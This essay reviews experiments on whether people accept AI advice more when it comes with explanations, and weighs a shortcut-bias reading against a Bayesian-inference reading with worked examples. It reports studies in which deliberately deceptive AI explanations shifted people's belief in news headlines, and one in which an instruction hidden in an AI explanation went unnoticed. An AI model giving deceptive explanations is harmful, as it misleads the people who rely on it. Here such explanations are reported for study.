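# Is Accepting Explained AI Advice a Bias or a Reasonable Inference?

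## What the experiments found and two ways to read it

Explained advice is an AI system's recommendation together with reasons for it, such as highlighted words in a text, similar past cases or a written argument. The person receiving it, such as a doctor, a fact-checker or someone buying a used car, makes the final decision. Designers add the reasons partly to help people notice when the AI is wrong, but experiments have mostly not found this benefit. People tend to accept explained advice more often than advice without reasons, and in several experiments they did so whether the advice was right or wrong.

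Researchers disagree about whether it is a mistake to accept AI advice because it comes with an explanation. Some think people take a mental shortcut when they see that reasons are given. Others think people treat an explanation as a sign that the system is reliable, which is sound reasoning if systems that give explanations are usually right.

### How researchers count acceptance

In a typical experiment, people judge a series of cases with AI advice that is right on some and wrong on others. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can measure separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. The usual measure of the problem is the overreliance rate, the share of wrong AI answers that people accept. Researchers also need the share of right AI answers that people accept, because a person who accepts everything does perfectly on the right answers and as badly as possible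 on the wrong ones.

People can agree with an AI without relying on it. If a person had already reached the same answer alone, it is unclear whether the advice made any difference, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves such cases out of its count. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines the reliance level as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own. Measuring this requires knowing what people would have answered without the AI. Many experiments show the advice from the start, so their acceptance figures include some agreement that would have happened anyway.

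The number of options also affects accuracy. With two options, anyone who rejects the AI's wrong answer gives the right one, but with four or five, a person can correctly distrust the AI and still get the question wrong.

### The experiment that started the dispute

The dispute goes back largely to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. But in the ones that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI alone did better than people working with it, so anything that made people follow the AI more would have raised their scores. For a fairer test, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good.

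In two of the tasks, people decided whether a beer review or an Amazon book review was mostly positive or mostly negative. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set, and people working alone in a pilot study scored 87% on beer and 85% on books. The third task used 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. About 100 people completed each condition.

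Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. This made the test demanding, because explanations had to improve on a percentage that already showed when the AI was unsure. Some groups also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer. For the reviews, software highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's verdict. For the LSAT questions, the researchers found no automatic method that worked, so one of them condensed the explanations in a test-preparation book to at most two sentences and wrote arguments in the same tone for the wrong options. Other groups saw arguments for the top two answers, or for one or two answers depending on the AI's confidence.

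Participants learned after each review whether they had been right. They earned five cents per correct review, with bonuses for accuracy above 90% and 95%. Nobody could reach those bonuses by always copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

On beer reviews, people working alone scored 0.82. When they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, they scored 0.89, higher than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the top answer, they scored 0.88, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve scores on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either.

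On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These opposite effects left overall accuracy flat. With 42 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones, a gain of one percentage point on the right ones cancels a loss of about five points on the wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations had increased "blind trust" in the AI.

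For book reviews, however, explaining the top answer improved accuracy by 5% on the cases where the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on books for themselves, so participants, who were getting feedback, learned to discount its advice. Participants' later comments are consistent with this. In a sample, 30% of the book group described mostly ignoring the AI, against 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT. One person in the book group stopped taking the AI's advice after it had led to two wrong answers. A person in the beer group, after several errors of their own, "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time" (Marvin was the AI's name). Bansal and colleagues proposed their explanation after seeing the results, but the comments do suggest that some people were responding to the AI's track record and not only to how its advice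 looked.

### How steady the effect is

Among recent studies, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) matches the question most closely. In it, 320 people judged from a short table of facts whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the frontier, supplied predictions that were right 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone received feedback after each case.

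People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave neutral explanations than when it gave only a prediction, but their accuracy did not change. When Marusich and colleagues split the cases afterwards, they found that much of the extra following was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further. Reliance seemed to taper off, perhaps because people found these explanations unconvincing.

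In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people decide whether the asking price in each of 16 used-car listings was reasonable or too high. The AI was right on 75% of the listings, and participants received no feedback. Half of them saw a written explanation with the advice. The experiment also varied whether people saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, and the figures here average over that. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that chance could easily produce.

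Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations led people to accept more good advice without also accepting more bad advice. When they tested directly whether explanations affected acceptance differently for right and wrong advice, they detected no difference. Each person saw only about four wrong recommendations, so the estimate for wrong advice is much less certain than the one for right advice. The results fit a small general increase in agreement at least as well as they fit an improvement in telling good advice from bad.

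Fact-checking produced a different result. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, with an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty score, and two clickable evidence documents. Four of the eight verdicts were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the score. For each claim, people chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts in the control group, 39.5% with verdict explanations, and 32.1% with uncertainty explanations. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the same study, reports a test specifically for overreliance, which found no significant difference between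 the groups (p = .307).

Warren and colleagues credit the evidence documents, which let people check whether the AI had read its sources properly. This is plausible, since participants reported using the evidence more than anything else on the screen, but the experiment can't show it because every group had the documents. Rejecting the AI's answer was also unusually easy, because doubtful participants could ask for more research instead of committing to an answer. And with about 70 people in each group, a four-point rise like the one for verdict explanations could be real and still go undetected. Explanations did seem to replace some of people's checking, since 83% of the control group opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups with explanations.

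The sharpest exception comes from LSAT questions, which Bansal and colleagues also used. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, selected ten questions, six of which ChatGPT-5 answered correctly. When people saw only the model's answers, they agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and found the correct option 27.5% of the time when the model was wrong. With the model's own explanations, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. The expert-written explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used raised them only to 68.3% and 36.2%.

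One possible reason for the gap is that a model arguing for a wrong answer leaves faults a careful reader can find, whereas in the 2021 experiment a person wrote the arguments for wrong options and tried to make them sound as good as the rest. But the groups had only 20 people each, and Cohen and colleagues found no similar effect on visual puzzles. There, people who read the model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, although the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

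Together, these experiments suggest fairly strongly that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's right answers. Their effect on acceptance of wrong answers varies with the task, the explanation and how easily people can check the answer.

### The shortcut reading and the inference reading

On the shortcut reading, people notice that the system gave reasons and accept its answer without weighing them, a habit psychologists call heuristic processing. The extra acceptance of wrong answers is then a bias, since briefly considering the reasons would have exposed at least some of the errors. This reading fits the beer reviews and the income predictions, where acceptance rose largely regardless of whether the AI was right. It fits the LSAT questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment less well, because explanations there made people better at catching errors, which they could not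 have done by merely noticing that the AI gave reasons.

On the inference reading, accepting explained advice is a sensible use of limited information. A person facing a single case does not know whether the AI is wrong about it, but may know how often such systems are right and how convincing the reasons look. If good reasons accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, an explanation that offers them should raise the person's confidence by the amount given by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence). Someone who reasons this way will accept more right answers and, unavoidably, some more wrong ones, but will do better overall.

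The weak point of the inference reading is that the AI in these experiments was about as accurate with explanations as without them, so the presence of an explanation was no evidence of accuracy. A defender of the inference has to argue either that the content of the explanations was informative, or that participants had a reasonable expectation, formed outside the experiments, that systems that explain themselves are more reliable.

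The used-car data show why we can't use the overreliance rate to decide between the two readings. The table sorts every 100 decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its answer. The number before each arrow is for people without explanations, and the number after it is for people with them. All numbers are rounded to whole decisions.

| | Person accepts the AI's answer | Person rejects it |
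|---|---|---|
| AI is right (75 decisions) | 52 → 56 | 23 → 19 |
| AI is wrong (25 decisions) | 15 → 16 | 10 → 9 |

The overreliance rate comes only from the bottom row. Before rounding, it is 60% without explanations and 62% with them, so explanations did slight harm by this measure. Correct decisions, in the top left and bottom right cells, rose from 62 to 65. Mishra and colleagues call this a blind-adherence paradox, a term from earlier work. They mean that when the AI is better than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy, even if they become no better at spotting its errors.

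Someone who accepted every recommendation would have an overreliance rate of 100%, the worst possible, but would be right 75 times in 100, well ahead of either group. The results would be the same whether they accepted everything because the explanations looked impressive or because they had worked out that the AI judged car prices better than they did. Someone who could get 90 in 100 right alone would also have an overreliance rate of 100% if they accepted everything, but they would make 15 fewer correct decisions than they would alone. The same overreliance rate can therefore result from a good policy or a bad one.

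Guo and colleagues point to a related contradiction in the research literature. When people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, it seems natural to conclude that they follow the AI too little. Yet when researchers break down the lost performance in the usual way, they often find that most of it comes from accepting wrong advice, which they label overreliance. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of overreliance mixes up two separate errors, misjudging how likely the AI is to be right and making the wrong choice about whether to follow it given that belief.

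Judging a particular study or interface therefore takes several further steps. They are best taken in this order, because the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. Find out how people processed the explanation, and in particular whether they weighed its content or reacted to its presence.
2. Work out how far the explanation should have raised their confidence. This depends on whether it looks sound more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.
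3. Work out what an ideal decision-maker would have scored with the same information, and how often that decision-maker would have followed the AI.
4. Check whether participants knew enough, for example about the AI's accuracy and the payoffs, for a departure from the ideal to count as bias.
5. Compare what people actually did in published experiments with that ideal, and separate the losses from following the AI too much or too little from the losses from following it in the wrong cases.
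6. Count what it costs to check an explanation, and ask whether checking was worth the effort.
7. Choose an interface, bearing in mind that the evidence may leave both readings open.

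## Judging how people processed the explanation

The shortcut reading claims that people do not weigh the AI's reasons and that they would decide better if they did. Most of the research is about the first claim. Judging a real case requires checking both, because a person can have good reasons to skip an explanation, or can read all of it and still accept a wrong answer.

### The dual-process account

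According to dual-process theory in psychology, people think in two modes: System 1, which is fast and automatic and works by rules of thumb, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and tiring. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used the theory to explain why explanations often fail to help people catch an AI's errors.

They argue that people form a general view of how competent the AI is and apply it to case after case, rather than studying each explanation to separate plausible advice from faulty advice, as designers assume they will. Giving any reasons at all makes the AI look more competent, so people accept more of its answers, including wrong ones. People rely on a general view because studying every explanation takes mental effort, which they avoid when they can. Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University found this preference for avoiding effort across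 more than 100 studies, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*.

The last step has the least support. Buçinca and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues for it, but that experiment recorded people's answers, not how they read the explanations. The rise in wrong answers on beer reviews fits the account, but it would also fit people who weighed the highlighted words and found them convincing.

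Buçinca and colleagues write that rules of thumb serve people well in most everyday decisions, and that rules which grow out of long experience are part of expertise, although experts fall into biases too. "Take its answer unless something looks off" is a good rule for someone who has used an AI for a year and found it nearly always right, but a poor one for someone who formed it in the first minute from the look of the screen. Researchers have since tried to name this difference. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, they distinguish "cognitive offloading", in which a person uses a tool to assist their own reasoning, from "cognitive surrender", in which the person adopts the machine's judgment wholesale. Either one can lead to the same choice in a single case.

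### Making people think before they answer

If people using an ordinary interface are not weighing the explanations, making them think should change their answers even though the information stays the same. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor, choosing each from about ten options.

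The simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. When it failed, it overlooked the high-carbohydrate ingredient in the picture, so it suggested replacing something already low in carbohydrates. Each participant answered 12 scored questions with each of two interfaces, and the AI got three of each 12 wrong.

Two plain interfaces showed the advice immediately, with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized and, for each suggested replacement, the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and similarity in flavor. One of them added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. Three others had what Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt quick decisions. In the first, people had to click a button to see the advice. In the second, they answered alone and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.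 Some participants also worked without any AI.

The table covers the first choice, which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Plain explained advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| Gave a different wrong answer | – | 27% | 26% |

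Buçinca and colleagues found that the three forcing designs cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, with no significant differences among the designs. When the AI had missed the right ingredient, people using these designs found it more than three times as often. When they scored ingredient and replacement together, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

The forcing designs did not raise overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the plain interfaces and about 67% of the time with the forcing ones. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss offset most of the large gain on questions it got wrong.

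Someone who could not check the AI, but suspected it was better at this than they were, should have accepted every suggestion. They would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time, far more often than any group in the experiment. But participants could check the suggestions. Working alone, people found the right ingredient on 49% of the questions that the AI got wrong. With plain explained advice they found it on 8%, even though the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognized and the one it missed was visible in the photograph. A person who compared the list with the picture would have caught many of these errors. This is good evidence that people using the plain interfaces left useful information unread.

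The experiment is weaker evidence about explanations. Every interface with AI advice also had an explanation, so we cannot tell whether people would have accepted fewer wrong answers from an AI that gave no reasons. Participants also had little to gain from being careful. They earned $2.50, and only the top performer in each of three batches got a $3 bonus.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but those differences could have been due to chance. People who said they trusted the AI more were also more likely to accept its wrong answers.

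Buçinca and colleagues then split participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The forcing designs helped both halves find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. In these cases, the share of entirely correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy thinking and from 3% to 6% among the other half, which was not a significant gain. People who enjoy thinking were also the ones who rated the forcing designs as significantly less trustworthy and less appealing.

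With the plain interfaces, people who enjoy thinking accepted 77% of the AI's wrong choices of ingredient, while the others accepted 50%. This fits the effort account badly, because if people accepted wrong advice mainly out of laziness, those who enjoy thinking should have accepted less of it. Part of the gap arises because the others made many more mistakes of their own, and with ten options a person can avoid the AI's error by making a different one. The people who enjoy thinking were also much better at the task overall, and some of them may have worked out that the AI was usually right.

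Buçinca and colleagues connect their findings to earlier work from the same group, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). That paper found that asking people to predict the AI's output, a common way to test explanations, can give different results from asking them to make the decision themselves. It suggests this is because predicting the AI's output makes people attend to it. In one of its examples, an AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error anyone could see by comparing the photograph with the explanation. So when a study reports that an explanation helps people spot errors, it matters whether the participants had to make their own decision or only had to study the explanation.

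### What people looked at and what they skipped

Other researchers have tried to observe more directly how people process explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict from a table of data whether a university student would graduate or drop out. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's, then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases, and nobody learned whether their answers were correct. Some of the 283 participants saw no explanation. The others saw which facts had counted most in the AI's prediction, shown as colored highlighting in the table, a bar chart or written text.

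As a test, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the text or chart explanations, telling participants to choose the obviously wrong option. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

Spillner and colleagues decided that this was not evidence of inattention. The hidden test was in the easiest case of the set, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them, so even a careful person had almost nothing to learn from the explanation. People spent about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Those who spent under two seconds on the final decision were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people took longer on hard cases.

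The results are more troubling for cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer. Among people new to AI who saw text explanations, 73.3% switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong and 76.7% switched when it was right. They were following the AI, and the text barely helped them tell good advice from bad. People who had used AI before switched less often with the same kind of text, 36.9% of the time when the AI was wrong and 51.1% when it was right. Spillner and colleagues report these subgroup figures without statistical tests, and some of the groups must have been small.

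A rough calculation suggests that the newcomers' choices were about as good as the experienced users'. Participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time and the AI was right 73.3% of the time. There were only two options, so whenever a participant and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. If their mistakes were unrelated, the AI would be right in about 59 of every 100 disagreements. At the switching rates above, newcomers would end up with the right answer in about 56 of them. Experienced users would too, because they avoided more bad advice but also turned down more good advice. Someone who always switched would get 59 right. A newcomer who found nothing in the text to separate right answers from wrong ones, and guessed that the AI was the better judge, had no reason to act differently.

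It is harder to argue that a careful person would respond to the design of the explanation. The highlighting, the bar chart and the text all carried the same kind of information, yet only the chart and the text made people significantly more likely to switch. Someone weighing the content should react about equally to all three. But Spillner and colleagues tested the highlighting and the version without explanations in a first round, and the chart and text in a second, after replacing a scripted AI with a real model. Some of the difference may therefore come from the change of AI or of participants.

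In their data, the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up. Forcing designs that make people answer first could lower the overreliance rate by leading them to check the advice more carefully, or just by making them more attached to their own view.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom plan shifts, as they reviewed software suggestions for changing a ward's rota. Each person saw six suggestions with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. When reasons were present, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the rota fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. On average, people accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 of the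 six without.

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanation replaced some of people's own checking and served as a "reassurance cue". They compare it to "placebic" explanations, which reassure people regardless of their content.

That claim is stronger than the data support. Any extra text on a screen takes some of the viewing time, so the rota's share was likely to fall, and the study found no reliable change in the number of seconds people spent on the rota. The reasons were also true, because the software derived each one from the same penalty score it had used to choose the change. A planner who reads that a change reduces overstaffing knows what to look for and may need less time to find it. Giving reasons hardly changed acceptance, so they seem not to have reassured anyone into a different decision. A few participants never noticed the explanations. Rollwagen and colleagues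 did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so we can't say whether the planners should have looked at the rota for longer.

### Written arguments in a real screening task

The results so far don't show whether people lose anything by reading less. The best evidence that they can comes from *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), a field experiment that Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. In it, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 real entries to a global health challenge, deciding which should go on to the next round. Some decisions were unaided. For others, screeners saw a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, either alone or with a written rationale.

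The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which a screener could check against the application. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts and volunteers responded in the same way. A second 2025 paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that the extra agreement did not improve decisions compared with the bare recommendations. Screeners agreed more often when the rationale was persuasive and consistent across criteria, and the team suggests that they used coherence as a rule of thumb for quality.

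An abstract for a November 2026 talk, on TECHNIS's *Current Seminar* page, adds that the rationales mainly made people follow recommendations to reject. This led to more false negatives, which Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes as ideas that screeners rejected but an independent expert panel would have advanced. Wright's article opens with the possibility that explanations lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone, but the 2025 paper supports only the weaker claim that decisions were no better. An important difference between the two abstracts is that the 2025 one reports that both forms of AI help beat unaided screening, while the later one reports an improvement only for recommendations without a rationale.

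This experiment makes a stronger case for bias than the student predictions do. The recommendations were the same with and without the rationale, so a rationale was no sign of a better recommendation. Decisions would have improved if the rationales had helped screeners see which recommendations were sound. They should also have improved, as they did with the used cars, if the rationales had simply made screeners defer more across the board to an adviser that was better than they were. Decisions did not improve, which suggests that much of the extra deference went to bad rejections, which the screeners could have checked against the applications in front of them.

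The screeners can still be partly defended. On a subjective criterion, such as whether an idea is promising, a good argument is a legitimate reason to change one's mind, and there may be no fact to check it against. A careful screener needed to know that a language model can write a fluent case for either verdict, but many people in 2024 would not have known that. The screeners' decisions were also compared with a panel's opinion, which is a weaker basis for calling a decision wrong than the carbohydrate content of a meal.

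Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing an entry on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more on its advice were more likely to overrule it, especially when the advice included a rationale. Engagement may help people find errors, but Lane and colleagues acknowledge that people who already doubted the recommendation could equally have gone looking for grounds to reject it.

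### When the reasons themselves are bad

The most direct way to find out whether people weigh reasons is to change how good the reasons are. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, come closest to this. Their 589 participants rated 20 news headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise. The AI was sometimes right and sometimes wrong by design. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3, an early language model. (The preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives 1,192 participants. The published figure seems to leave out people who rated trivia statements instead of headlines.)

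Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason moved beliefs a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the wrong direction, respectively. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest feedback often confirmed what people already thought, so their ratings had less room to change.

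A careful reasoner would probably have been misled too. Participants believed they were working with an AI to judge the accuracy of statements, and they learned only at the end that some of its feedback was deceptive. Someone who expects an adviser to be honest should become more confident when the adviser gives a specific, relevant reason. Participants' expectation of honesty was false, but the experiment had given them no reason to doubt it.

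Two further results count against the idea that people respond only to the presence of reasons. Participants found explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, meaning that the reasons would not have supported the verdict even if true, so they were paying some attention to content. And people who did better on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, were not significantly less affected by the deceptive explanations. If the problem were too little System 2 thinking, they should have been less affected. Thinking harder helps people spot an invalid argument, but it does little against a valid argument from a false premise, because people need to know or look up the facts to see that the premise is false.

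People can also use explanations to catch more errors, even without expertise. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment in which non-experts who saw an AI's quality scores with explanations overruled 79.1% of the wrong scores, compared with 65.8% for those who saw only the scores. They also kept slightly more of the accurate scores, 95.2% against 92.9%. If they had taken the explanations only as a sign that the system was competent, they would have overruled fewer wrong scores than the other group.

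## Working out how far an explanation should raise confidence

Whether people study an explanation or only notice that it is there, we can ask how much it should have changed their minds. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so an AI that is right on 80% of cases has odds of 4 to 1 of being right on a typical one. The rule is then a single multiplication:

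odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) use it in *Argument Content and Argument Source* to measure how informative an argument is. Evidence should raise belief in the claim if the ratio is above 1 and lower it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, belief should not change, however much of that evidence there is.

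Arguments of the same form can have very different likelihood ratios. Hahn and colleagues compare the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them with the argument that a drug is safe because 50 published studies found no side effects. Both rely on a lack of contrary evidence, but 50 studies would probably have found side effects if there were any. Similarly, knowing that an AI gave reasons isn't enough to tell how much those reasons should raise confidence. A sound-looking explanation is diagnostic if explanations look sound more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong, which makes the likelihood ratio greater than 1.

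People given explained advice may conclude that the system is good because it offers explanations, or that a particular answer is right because its explanation looks sound. Either conclusion can be justified when the other is not.

### From the presence of an explanation to the quality of the system

Suppose that half of the systems on the market are good and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are poor and manage only 60%. Someone who can't tell which kind they are using should be 75% confident in an answer. Suppose also that 80% of the good systems explain their answers but only 40% of the poor ones do. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples are illustrative.)

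An explanation is then twice as likely to come from a good system as from a poor one, so its likelihood ratio is 2. The odds that the system is good rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which is a probability of two thirds. The chance that the answer is right becomes two thirds of 90% plus one third of 60%, which is 80%. The presence of an explanation should therefore raise the person's confidence from 75% to 80%, even before they read it.

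The shortcut reading criticizes this behavior, but it is correct in this imaginary market. An explanation justifies only a small change in confidence, though. Even if poor systems never gave explanations, confidence could rise no higher than 90%. Someone who trusts explained systems more should also trust unexplained ones less, and in this market confidence in a system that gives no reasons should fall to 67.5%.

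An explanation should also stop raising confidence once the person knows how accurate the system is, because it was useful only as a clue to that accuracy. Someone who has watched a system get 75% of its answers right should not raise that estimate because the system gives reasons. People who receive feedback after every case, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, gradually learn how accurate the system is.

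Trusting an answer because of the kind of system that produced it is a form of appeal to authority. Textbooks have traditionally called this a fallacy, on the principle that arguments should be judged by their content alone. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018) describes how this tradition has softened, with Bayesian researchers now treating facts about a source as evidence in many circumstances. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi disagrees in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak* (2016), arguing that an expert's word is weak support for a claim because it does not make the claim significantly more likely to be true.

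Both sides could accept the likelihood ratio as the test and still disagree about its size, which researchers can measure for an AI system. For example, if a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of the cases where the true answer is yes and 80% of the cases where it is no, its answers have a likelihood ratio of 4.

### From how sound the explanation looks to this answer

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and its explanations look sound for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a sound-looking explanation is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. The odds that the answer is right rise from 4:1 to 6:1, so confidence should rise from 80% to 85.7%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 answers.

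| | Explanation looks sound | Explanation looks unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (800) | 720 | 80 |
| Wrong answers (200) | 120 | 80 |
| Share of answers that are right | 85.7% | 50% |

An explanation that looks unsound is more informative than one that looks sound. It should lower confidence by 30 points, while a sound-looking one should raise it by about 6. Averaged over all explanations, these changes must cancel out, because the system is still right 80% of the time. Anyone whose confidence rises after every explanation is therefore not responding to the content of the explanations.

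An unsound explanation should also lower confidence in the system itself. In the earlier example of a market with good and poor systems, if the same 90% and 60% apply to both kinds, poor systems produce more unsound-looking explanations because they give more wrong answers. After seeing one such explanation, a user's confidence in the system's next answer should fall from 80% to about 76%.

So far the person has had no opinion of their own. Now suppose they answer yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy, their errors are independent of the AI's, and they disagree with the AI on this case. They disagree with 70% of the AI's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, so the disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 3/7 for the AI being right. The odds become 4 × 3/7, or 12 to 7, a 63% chance that the AI is right. If the explanation looks sound, the odds rise to 18 to 7, or 72%, and the person should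 switch to the AI's answer. If it looks unsound, the odds fall to 3 to 7, or 30%, and the person should not switch.

This person will accept 60% of the wrong answers that they first disagreed with, because 60% of wrong answers come with a sound-looking explanation. Nobody could do better with the same information. The usual overreliance rate is higher, at 72%, if it counts every agreement with a wrong answer, because the person makes the same mistake as the AI on 30% of its wrong answers and has no reason to change their mind on those.

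Without explanations, the same person should have accepted every answer, since the AI is more likely to be right when they disagree. Explanations should lower their overreliance rate from 100% to 72%. For someone who is 85% accurate alone, explanations should raise overreliance instead. This person should reject unexplained advice that they disagree with, because the AI is right in only 41% of those cases. When the explanation looks sound, the AI is right 51% of the time, just enough to justify switching to its answer.

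| Person's accuracy alone | Wrong answers accepted: no explanation → explanation | Overall accuracy: no explanation → explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% → 72% | 80% → 83.2% |
| 85% | 15% → 66% | 85% → 85.6% |

Both people use the same explanations perfectly. With them, one person accepts far fewer wrong answers than before, while the other accepts more than four times as many as before and gains less than one point in accuracy. So a rise in the overreliance rate after a designer adds explanations does not by itself show that anyone reasoned badly.

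These results depend partly on the assumption of independence. If the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the more accurate of the two deserves even more weight when they disagree. On a yes-or-no question, whichever is more accurate overall is also right in more of the disagreements, however much their errors overlap. Counting the same doubt twice is more dangerous. Someone may disagree with the AI because of one odd fact, then find its explanation unsound for ignoring that fact. They have one reason to reject the answer, but multiplying the two ratios would count it twice.

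### When the inference fails

The inference goes wrong when people keep using an old likelihood ratio after the true one has fallen towards 1. The ratio falls this way when nearly every system explains its answers. If 95% of good systems and 90% of poor ones do so, the ratio is about 1.06, and an explanation should raise confidence in the advice only from 75% to 75.4%. A missing explanation would be stronger evidence, lowering confidence to 70%. Good and poor language models alike now write reasons on request, so an explanation from one of them is very weak evidence that the system is good.

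When an experimenter decides at random who sees explanations from the same AI, the presence of explanations is no longer linked to the AI's reliability, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A participant who still makes the inference they would make outside the experiment will be 80% confident in an AI that deserves 75%, and the researcher will record too much trust. But that inference may be right for the systems the participant uses at home and at work, and someone who sees only one version of the interface cannot tell that the link is missing. Even with random assignment, participants can still learn from how sound an explanation looks if the AI's reasons tend to be worse when its answers are wrong.

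That second inference fails when explanations look equally sound for right and wrong answers, as they may have done in Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task. Such uninformative explanations do most harm to people who are more accurate than the AI. Suppose that explanations look sound for 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, but people respond as if explanations were 1.5 times as likely to look sound for a right answer as for a wrong one. The person who is 70% accurate alone loses almost no accuracy, because they do well to follow this AI nearly all the time anyway. The person who is 85% accurate alone drops to about 80%.

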